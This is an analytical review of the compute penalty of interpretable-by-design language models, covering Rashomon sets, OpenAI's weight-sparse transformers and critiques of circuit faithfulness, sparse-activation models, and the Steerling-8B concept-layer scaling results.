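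*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for seven kinds of model that predict loan defaults from 23 features in data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Their accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. An interpretable model that adds up risk scores was the most accurate, while an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2% and a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. Accuracies varied by two or three points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which the best opaque method outperformed the main transparent one, though by less than 5% on average.

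Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many data sets allow a large number of quite different models that are almost equally accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f that satisfies

training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss + θ

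where θ is a small tolerance. If the set is large, it probably contains some simple models. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 possible models are good, and that 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple ones are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 100 models are good, the same confidence takes 5,156 simple ones.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, and good models can be far rarer than this. When they sampled decision trees on 38 public data sets, a "large" Rashomon set contained about 10⁻³⁷% of the trees. At that rate, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one. Another of their theorems drops the random sampling and instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close together have similar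 losses. These assumptions are plausible for decision trees, since a shallow tree can often imitate a deep one. For language models, the first assumption is most of what is in dispute, because it means that every good network has a readable one close to it.

The Rashomon effect is strongest in noisy data, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one loses a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how such noise leads analysts to simpler models. A complex model fits the noise in the training data and then does badly on new cases, so the analyst switches to a simpler family of models, a larger fraction of which perform about as well as the best one in the family. Rudin says in Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that noise makes simple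 and complex models hard to tell apart statistically.

Dziugaite and colleagues treat this argument as a case within their own framework, where a restriction lowers the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error. The argument therefore depends partly on data being scarce. With enough examples, the noise averages out, and a complex model can outperform a simpler one if the underlying pattern is complex.

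### How far the results carry over to language

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems from non-noisy ones, in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin counts both vision and language as non-noisy, says that extremely complex networks dominate them, and does not claim that tables and text behave alike. Rudin and colleagues add that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the answers without noise.

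Next-token prediction includes both uncertain and nearly certain cases. Many continuations are possible after "She opened the", which is why loss has a floor well above zero. But a model still has to store an enormous number of facts for cases like "The capital of France is", where there is essentially one continuation.

Researchers can also compare language models far more precisely than models of loan defaults, because they can test on millions of tokens rather than a few thousand loan records. If the difference between two models' losses varies by about 1 nat from token to token, a test on 10 million independent tokens measures the average difference to within about 0.0003 nats, which makes it easy to rank models that a few thousand records couldn't distinguish.

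*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a quick test for a large Rashomon set: run many different algorithms and see whether they perform about equally well. Text does poorly on this test, at least when measured by compute, because the LSTM needs many times as much compute as the transformer. In Semenova and colleagues' 38 data sets, a large Rashomon set never occurred together with large differences between algorithms.

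The meaning of "interpretable" also changes. Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card, and a language model contains far too much information for that. A concept layer or a sparse network makes some of the parts readable, but the whole model is still enormous. The closest precedent is in vision, where Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. They are about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from. However, the readable layer sits on top of an ordinary network, which still does most of the computation. Madsen and colleagues likewise build their interpretable language models by adding a concept layer to a backbone network.

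Finally, finding a simple model can take much more computation than fitting a complex one, but this hardly matters for tabular data. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds to find. Even if that were 100 times longer than a standard method needs, the extra time would be acceptable, whereas the same ratio would be prohibitive for a large language model.

### Sign and growth of the compute penalty

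A Rashomon set guarantees a small gap in loss, but a small gap in loss can still mean a large compute penalty. On the worked example's baseline curve, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP can have a loss 0.13 nats above the baseline's and still match a baseline trained with half the compute. At 10²² FLOP the margin is 0.05 nats, and at 10²⁵ it is 0.017. To keep the penalty at 2×, the tolerance θ has to shrink as training compute grows, and a smaller tolerance means a smaller Rashomon set. The argument that a model can be interpretable without a compute penalty is therefore weakest at the largest scales.

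Superposition is another reason to expect a similar penalty. In the extreme case of fully connected layers with one feature per neuron, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, whereas the lower bound on weights when features share neurons grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The penalty would then rise steeply with scale. A design could avoid this rise by allowing some overlap or skipping computation on zeros. Restricting a model to a fixed list of concepts, with no side channel for other information, would raise the floor of its loss curve, because larger baseline models keep learning rare features that the list omits.

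| Argument | Sign of the penalty | Growth with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set of models | Never below 1× against the best design of any kind; can be below 1× against a fixed baseline | None implied, but any benefit from scarce data fades if data grow faster than models |
| Lost overlap between features | Above 1×, and very large if zeros count | Grows, unless the design skips zeros or allows some overlap |
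| Gentle or strong pressure | Near 1× for gentle pressure, far above it for strong pressure; below 1× if the constraint fits the data | None implied |
| Many equally good models | Near 1× if the Rashomon set is large | Grows if the loss gap stays fixed |

None of the arguments yields a number for a particular design. In experiments, the change in the penalty between small and large models is more informative than its value at any one size, because a penalty near 1× in a small model is compatible with every row of the table. Madsen and colleagues report that their concept layer shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount. If the shift favours the baseline, the penalty grows with scale.

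## Training experiments with mostly zero weights

If multiplications by zero count as compute, a design that leaves features little room to overlap should carry an enormous penalty. OpenAI's sparse-weight language models are the most direct test of this. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability. (This team is separate from Gao and Meng's, which wrote the survey of intrinsic methods.)

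### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and a width of 2,048, meaning that the model passes 2,048 numbers per token from one layer to the next. They learn to predict Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The data set has 35 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are simple and repetitive in the hope that small models would develop recognisable circuits.

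Training lowers the loss in the usual way, except that after every update the program keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The program starts with every weight available and steadily lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training.

Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero at most points in the network. They add one dense component, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

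Methods other than zeroing weights can also encourage sparse connections between features. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends zeroing weights as a simple way to be sure that no stray interactions remain, though at "a terrible cost" in training.

### Scoring a model by its smallest circuits

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible completions. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string. A third tests whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two.

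A pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still do each task. It gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one of the 2,048 numbers. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. The program adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

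The score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in the remaining circuit. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects nodes in the circuit. Tuning the pruning takes 256 runs per task, so scoring one model on all 20 tasks takes 5,120 runs.

At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When Gao and colleagues deleted a task's circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on that task collapsed.

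Allowing fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed made circuits smaller but raised loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and lowered loss. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, and each neuron has fewer connections. However, doubling the width roughly quadruples the total number of weights, and an ordinary chip multiplies by all of them, including the zeros. Improving the tradeoff between capability and interpretability this way therefore takes a lot of compute.

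Extra training text, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This complicates the compute penalty, which is calculated as if researchers spend each budget in whatever way gives the lowest loss. For these models, that could mean training on more text and ending up with a less readable network. A fair sweep would need to compare sparse models with similar circuit sizes as well as find the lowest loss.

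Circuit size is also only a proxy for understanding, and it can conflict with other scores. For example, allowing more nonzero weights makes circuits larger but generally makes it easier to replace their nodes' activity with simple on/off values.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for closing a string is the clearest example of what the extra compute provides. It relies on attention, which a transformer uses to move information between tokens. At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key for each earlier token. It then copies values from the tokens whose keys match best.

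Suppose the code contains an opening bracket and a double quotation mark, followed by some text. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The final token therefore attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
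3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final token. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine edges, so a person could inspect all of them. A single neuron in a dense model of width 2,048 has 4,096 connections.

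Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. One of the two harder circuits decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal, so the model would no longer detect that it was inside a nested list. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar capability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count. But this circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anybody could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

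### Where the 100 to 1,000× comes from

Gao and colleagues state the range once and do not estimate how much each cause contributes to it. They also do not fit a scaling law, so it is impossible to tell whether the penalty grows with scale. They compare their models with dense transformers, and the penalty would probably be larger against a good mixture-of-experts model.

Multiplying by zeros could account for all of the compute penalty. A model with eight layers of width 2,048 has about 400 million weights, of which 400,000 are nonzero at the most extreme sparsity. If a dense model with 400,000 weights reached the same loss on the same text, the penalty would be 1,000× with the zeros counted and 1× without them. If matching the sparse model took a dense model with four million weights, the penalty would be 100× with the zeros counted and 0.1× without them. These dense models are hypothetical,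 but they show that the stated range doesn't imply that sparse networks learn badly.

Training is also inefficient. Many neurons die during training, meaning they stop contributing anything, and Gao and colleagues think their procedure explores the possible sets of connections poorly. They expect better methods to help with both problems.

Skipping the zeros would save much less arithmetic in training than in running the trained model. Training takes six operations per weight per token, and two of them calculate how each weight should change. Those two have to include the zeroed weights, because their results are used to decide which zeroed weights should return. Even if the other four operations skipped every zero, training would still take a third of the original arithmetic, so a penalty of 1,000× would fall only to about 330×. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the choice of which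 weights return or spreading the work over many steps.

Starting with a dense network increases the compute needed for training. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Reducing the share faster led to a similar final loss in some experiments, so this extra compute may be avoidable. The optimizer, which sets the size of each adjustment, also keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of these averages saved memory but made the model learn noticeably worse.

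Hardware is a separate problem, because modern AI chips get their speed from loading and multiplying whole blocks of neighbouring numbers in specialised units called Tensor Cores. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered among zeros don't form useful blocks, so a program that skips the zeros normally has to use the slower units.

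Based on those speeds alone, skipping zeros should be faster than multiplying by them once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it was faster only below 1%, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is also inefficient. If the two methods are equally fast at 1%, skipping zeros would make a model with 0.1% nonzero weights only about ten times faster, even though it removes 99.9% of the multiplications. The chips also have a special mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four numbers, but this can at most double the speed and usually achieved less.

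Gao and colleagues think the software problems can be solved, but they left most of them unsolved because faster code would have made it harder to try new ideas quickly. But they argue that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency, even on chips designed for sparse models. Such a chip has to send each weight individually to the right place, and the wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. It is unknown how much of the 100 to 1,000× overhead would remain after the fixable problems were solved.

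In a LessWrong post announcing the work, leogao (2025) called it unlikely that developers will ever pretrain frontier models this way. The main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so at the stated penalty of 100 to 1,000 times, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate assumes that the penalty doesn't grow with scale and that training hasn't improved in other ways.

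### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is only useful if the full model computes its answer in the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest standard, causal scrubbing. That standard requires that replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other text does no harm. In early tests, this was much harder to satisfy than their own check, which substitutes the node's average value. Two values that supposedly mean the same thing should also be interchangeable, which was true of their circuits for some tasks but not others.

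In February 2026, Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated the main result on a smaller scale. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero. On two language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they were not what the full models used.

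Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model completes a sentence such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the ordinary task. There was no reason for the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense version, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that served other purposes.

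Drori also compared the same components before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit succeeded only because the remaining nodes responded to names and little else. Some nodes changed meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

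The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender from the second name. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence.

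These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori's models were smaller, and Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though even the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite in similar experiments, but they considered the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear.

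Another commenter had seen the same problem with a different method of dividing up a network. A program that can delete many nodes at once can choose deletions whose effects happen to cancel out and give the right answer. The commenter's remedy is to have a second program choose which deleted nodes to restore, to make the loss as high as possible. Faithful circuits should pass this test, but not those that depend on a lucky combination of deletions.

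Drori blames the pruning program and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The compute penalty is unaffected, but the 16-fold reduction in circuit size is less certain, because nobody has shown that the reduction holds under a pruning method that finds faithful circuits.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then read those passages and wrote a short Python function to describe them, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the description, the researchers restored the weight only where the function applied. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. They rejected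 descriptions that applied to more than half of the text.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
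| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models' advantage widens as the test becomes stricter, which suggests that many of the dense models' descriptions fitted the sample by luck. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably. These results support the claim that sparse training makes a network more readable, without relying on the disputed circuits. But most nonzero weights failed, and a description of when a weight matters does not explain what it computes. Some failures may be due to the method, since a short function of nearby tokens can't express an idea such as "this word refers to a person". Changing the language model also shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better.

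### Cheaper routes and larger models

OpenAI sees two ways around the cost: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient methods of training for interpretability.

Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at the first with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one that was already trained. At each layer, a pair of translators converted the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. Training penalised poor translations, and also penalised departures from the dense model's predictions when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of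 code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

Training the sparse model still takes a lot of compute, even with bridges. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this by training it only on text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal. People could then keep using the dense model and study the sparse one to help explain it.

Another option is to make a finished model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for the attention layers alone and aims to preserve the model's performance. In GPT-2, the most important attention heads before and after the change showed limited overlap, though more than chance would predict, so the result is better understood as a new, more readable model than as an explanation of the old one. Simply deleting weights may not make a model easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026)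 found that vision transformers with up to 90% of their weights removed after training had slightly larger circuits than the dense model.

Experiments with larger models have kept a much larger share of the weights nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to write steps of mathematical proofs. At most 90% of the weights were zero, so at least about 42 million were nonzero. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes doing so as an open problem.

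Software that speeds up sparse models has also targeted milder sparsity so far. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reports faster multiplication on H100 chips for matrices with 50% to 70% zeros, but only for running models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) also covers training, and finds that a mild penalty during training can produce high sparsity with almost no loss of performance. Neither paper shows how much time such software would save for a model in which only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

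Limiting how many neurons are active at once, while leaving the weights dense, may take considerably less extra training compute than making most weights zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and how many could be active for each token. It estimates that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the loss the same.

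That figure compares two constrained models, and the compute penalty is larger against an unconstrained baseline. Korznikov and colleagues' main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active, and it matched the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. Its layers contain about 5.7 times as many weights, including attention weights. Both models trained on the same text, so training the main model's layers takes about 5.7 times the compute if every multiplication is counted. Descriptions of its neurons correctly predicted whether they would respond to new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the dense model and 50% for guessing. The comparison uses one small model of each kind, and the researchers did not search for the best size at each compute budget, so the penalty could be quite different at a larger scale.

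## Training experiments with a layer of named concepts

To build a model with a concept layer, researchers choose a list of concepts before training, then train the model to express its predictions through them. In a sparse network, they still have to work out what each neuron stands for. The largest experiment with a concept layer is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights built by Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs. They report that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty rather than one that grows with scale. Their results show no sign of a growing penalty, but the direct comparisons cover a narrow range of compute and don't establish how large the penalty is.

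### From classifiers to language models

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classification. A model that grades knee X-rays, for instance, might first estimate whether the image shows bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then calculate the grade from those estimates alone. Its training images need labels for these concepts as well as the correct grades.

Later designs loosened the bottleneck to recover accuracy. In 2024, Aya Ismail and others added a second channel for information that the labelled concepts miss. Ismail went on to design Steerling-8B's architecture.

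Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottlenecks for language tasks, using a short list of concepts for each data set. They used ChatGPT to define the concepts for film reviews, business reviews and news stories. The news concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. A general-purpose language model needs a far longer list because it also has to handle subjects such as contract law, Python and recipes.

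### How the layer splits a prediction

A transformer's last step turns its internal state, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers per token, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Higher scores become higher probabilities. Madsen and colleagues insert the concept layer just before this step. It writes the internal state h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k comes from 33,732 named concepts, and u comes from 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual ε is the part that k and u do not reproduce. Each concept has a list of 4,096 numbers, which the layer multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. Because the last step is linear, every token's score is the sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. A score of 9 for "goalkeeper" might consist of 4 from a concept for football matches, 1 from other named concepts, 3 from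 learned concepts and 1 from the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 learned concepts contribute to each token.

The equation holds even if the concepts are random, because a large residual can make up the difference. Training therefore has to make the concepts, rather than the residual, carry the information. It adds three objectives to ordinary prediction: the named concepts should match the labels, the learned concepts should reproduce what the named ones leave out, and the two groups should not carry the same information.

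The labels apply to chunks of roughly 100 tokens and don't specify which token expresses the concept. The training program therefore calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk:

p(chunk) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens give 0.78. A single confident token is enough to satisfy a positive label.

The program also randomly drops some of the residual so that the model can't rely on it, and sometimes replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels. This replacement is meant to limit leakage, in which an activation carries information beyond what its name describes. For example, if the activation for "sports" also encodes a person's gender, its contribution to a score is numerically correct, but its name misleads the reader.

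How much the layer reduces capability depends heavily on the residual. Madsen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights both with and without the residual. Without it, the loss was higher from the start and stayed much higher, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a story, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so they kept the residual. Yet Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had already called interpretability a "fixed tax" while describing a layer with no residual.

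Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the finished model, reports that deleting its residual only slightly affects several benchmarks. The two results can both be right, because the finished model was trained with a residual that was sometimes missing, and benchmark scores are less sensitive than loss. But the scaling results below are for the lenient layer, and a strict bottleneck would probably reduce capability more.

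### The arithmetic of the layer and its labels

Part of the penalty follows directly from the layer's size. The concept list stays the same length however large the model is, so the layer takes up most of a tiny model and little of a large one. Madsen and colleagues give a formula for the operations per token, which yields these ratios:

| Weights in the underlying transformer | Compute per token with the layer, relative to without |
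|---|---|
| 9 million | 2.9× |
| 87 million | 1.5× |
| 198 million | 1.3× |
| 780 million | 1.14× |
| 1.5 billion | 1.10× |
| 8 billion | 1.03× |

If the layer did not affect how well the model learned from each token, these ratios would be the compute penalties. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a compute-optimal ordinary model has very roughly 300 million weights, so the penalty from the arithmetic alone would be about 1.25×. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it has very roughly 900 million weights, and the penalty would be about 1.13×.

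The layer also runs efficiently on hardware because it uses ordinary dense multiplications, unlike scattered sparse weights, which are slow to run. Steerling-8B's main training run used 320 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days. That works out to roughly 37% of the chips' maximum speed, which is normal for a large language model.

The labels take more effort to produce. A language model with 24 billion weights first tagged 44 million chunks of text with free-form phrases, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Madsen and colleagues grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that made little sense, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. People who rated a sample of the names generally found them apt. A smaller model with 0.6 billion weights then learned to assign the concepts and labelled 11 billion chunks (1.5 trillion tokens).

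At two operations per weight per token, labelling the corpus took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the initial tagging took at least 3 × 10²⁰. Together they used about 3% of the 7.6 × 10²² FLOP that Steerling-8B took to train, so the labels roughly double the layer's small arithmetic overhead. The labels are imperfect. Another language model rated how well they fitted held-out text at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken from the original tags.

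### What happens to the penalty as compute grows

Madsen and colleagues ran IsoFLOP sweeps on four families of model to find out whether the concept layer affects learning. Two families are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. The other two are diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order within a block. One family of each kind has the concept layer.

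For each family, they fitted a straight line to the best losses on logarithmic axes. The slope is the loss exponent, and a more negative value means loss falls faster as compute grows. They also fitted a curve that flattens toward a minimum loss.

| Family | Compute budgets (FLOP) | Loss exponent | Fitted floor, nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
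| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The "fixed offset" is the shift in these exponents, so the compute penalty changes with scale. For the autoregressive pair, when the baseline's compute rises tenfold, the concept model needs only 10^(0.060/0.070), or 7.2, times as much compute as before to match it. The penalty therefore shrinks by 28% with every tenfold increase in the baseline's compute. For the diffusion pair, it shrinks by 46%.

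Extrapolating these fits to Steerling-8B, which used 760 times as much compute as the largest baseline budget, gives an implausible result. If the diffusion penalty were 1.5× at 10²⁰ FLOP, it would fall to about 0.26× at Steerling-8B's scale, meaning the concept layer would reduce the compute needed by about three-quarters. Madsen and colleagues don't claim such a gain. They attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed concept list, which hurts the smallest models most and so makes performance appear to improve faster with compute than it does.

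The layer's arithmetic partly supports this explanation. By the estimates above, it would lower the penalty by about 10% between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, well short of 28% or 46%. The difference in budgets doesn't explain the rest. Loss curves flatten as they approach a floor, so testing the concept models at higher budgets should have made their slopes shallower, but they were steeper.

The fitted floors have the same problem. The floor is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both models in each pair predict the same kind of text. A concept layer can't make that text more predictable, yet the floor is lower for the model with concepts, by 0.66 nats in the autoregressive pair and 0.72 in the diffusion pair. Madsen and colleagues consider the comparison within each pair valid because both models' losses were measured in the same way, but they also say the floor absorbs the distortion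 from the smallest models. The lower values are therefore better read as a product of the fit. The intervals within each pair overlap, and the interval for the diffusion model with concepts covers more than two nats.

Other choices could also have affected the slopes. All the models used the same peak learning rate, so neither design was tuned separately. In the diffusion models, different ways of estimating the loss gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071, a wider range than the shift the concept layer produced.

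A more direct test would compare the paired models at the same budgets. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) fits the ratio of models' errors on two kinds of test data against compute, to show whether the gap between them persists, narrows or widens. The same method could be applied to the losses of two designs on the same text. Madsen and colleagues' data would allow such a fit only over a tenfold range, using three pairs of budgets. Two pairs match exactly, at 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the third, at 10²⁰ and 1.1 × 10²⁰, is close enough to use with a small correction. The budgets listed in their paper span a factor of 17 without the layer and 31 with it, although the paper describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute.

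### How large the penalty could be

Madsen and colleagues plot the losses of all four families but do not state a compute penalty, and the exponents alone are not enough to calculate one. They can, however, be used to convert a difference in loss into a compute penalty. On the autoregressive baseline's curve, which has an exponent of 0.060, a loss 1% higher at equal compute corresponds to a penalty of about 1.18× (1.01^(1/0.060)). A difference of 3% corresponds to 1.6×, and 5% to 2.3×.

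Gaps of this size are easy to miss on a chart. Ismail and colleagues remarked earlier that the two designs' benchmark curves "almost overlap", but the penalty could still be large enough for a developer to care about.

The layer's arithmetic gives a starting estimate of 1.13× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the extra training objectives also raised the loss by 2%, making up the difference would take about 1.4 times as much compute, for a total of roughly 1.6×. The labels could instead help the model learn, which would reduce the total. A penalty between 1.1× and 2× seems plausible at this scale, but this range is rough and applies only to a layer with a residual.

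Madsen and colleagues' sweep also leaves out any compute lost by choosing diffusion over the best autoregressive design, because it compares diffusion models only with each other. They chose diffusion for Steerling-8B partly because it makes explanations easier. A diffusion model is trained to predict text with tokens blanked out, so researchers can test what it would have predicted if a word were missing. An ordinary autoregressive model has no equivalent. Both baselines are also dense, which makes them easier to match than a good mixture-of-experts model.

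### The eight-billion-weight model and its forecast

Steerling-8B has no unconstrained counterpart, so it can't extend the comparison to a larger scale. It does test how well results from the small concept models predict the loss of a large one. The curve with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72.

That miss of 0.11 nats corresponds to a factor of about three in compute. The fitted floor for this family is 1.94, so the forecast lies 0.67 nats above the floor and the measured loss 0.78. The published forecasts and slope imply that the excess falls roughly as compute to the power −0.14, which gives

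(0.78 / 0.67)^(1/0.14) ≈ 3

Steerling-8B did as well as the curve predicted for a model trained with a third of its compute. (The same prediction error corresponds to a factor of about seven in compute on the worked example's curve, which is much closer to its floor at this scale.) The straight-line fit predicted 2.25 nats, an error of about 14× in compute.

Both figures compare a concept model with a forecast for concept models, so neither measures a compute penalty. But a forecast that can be wrong by 3× is too imprecise to distinguish a penalty of 1.1× from one of 2×. Some of the forecast error may come from differences in training. The small models trained only on real web text, while Steerling-8B also trained on synthetic text, code and mathematics. Its training also blanked out a growing share of the text over time, on a schedule that Madsen and colleagues later judged too aggressive.

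### The comparison with models trained on 2–16× more compute

The paper claims that Steerling-8B is competitive with openly released models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The February announcement gave the range as 2 to 10 times. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for the six other models, which makes its score about 11% lower in relative terms.

| Model | Average before instruction training | Average after instruction training |
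|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

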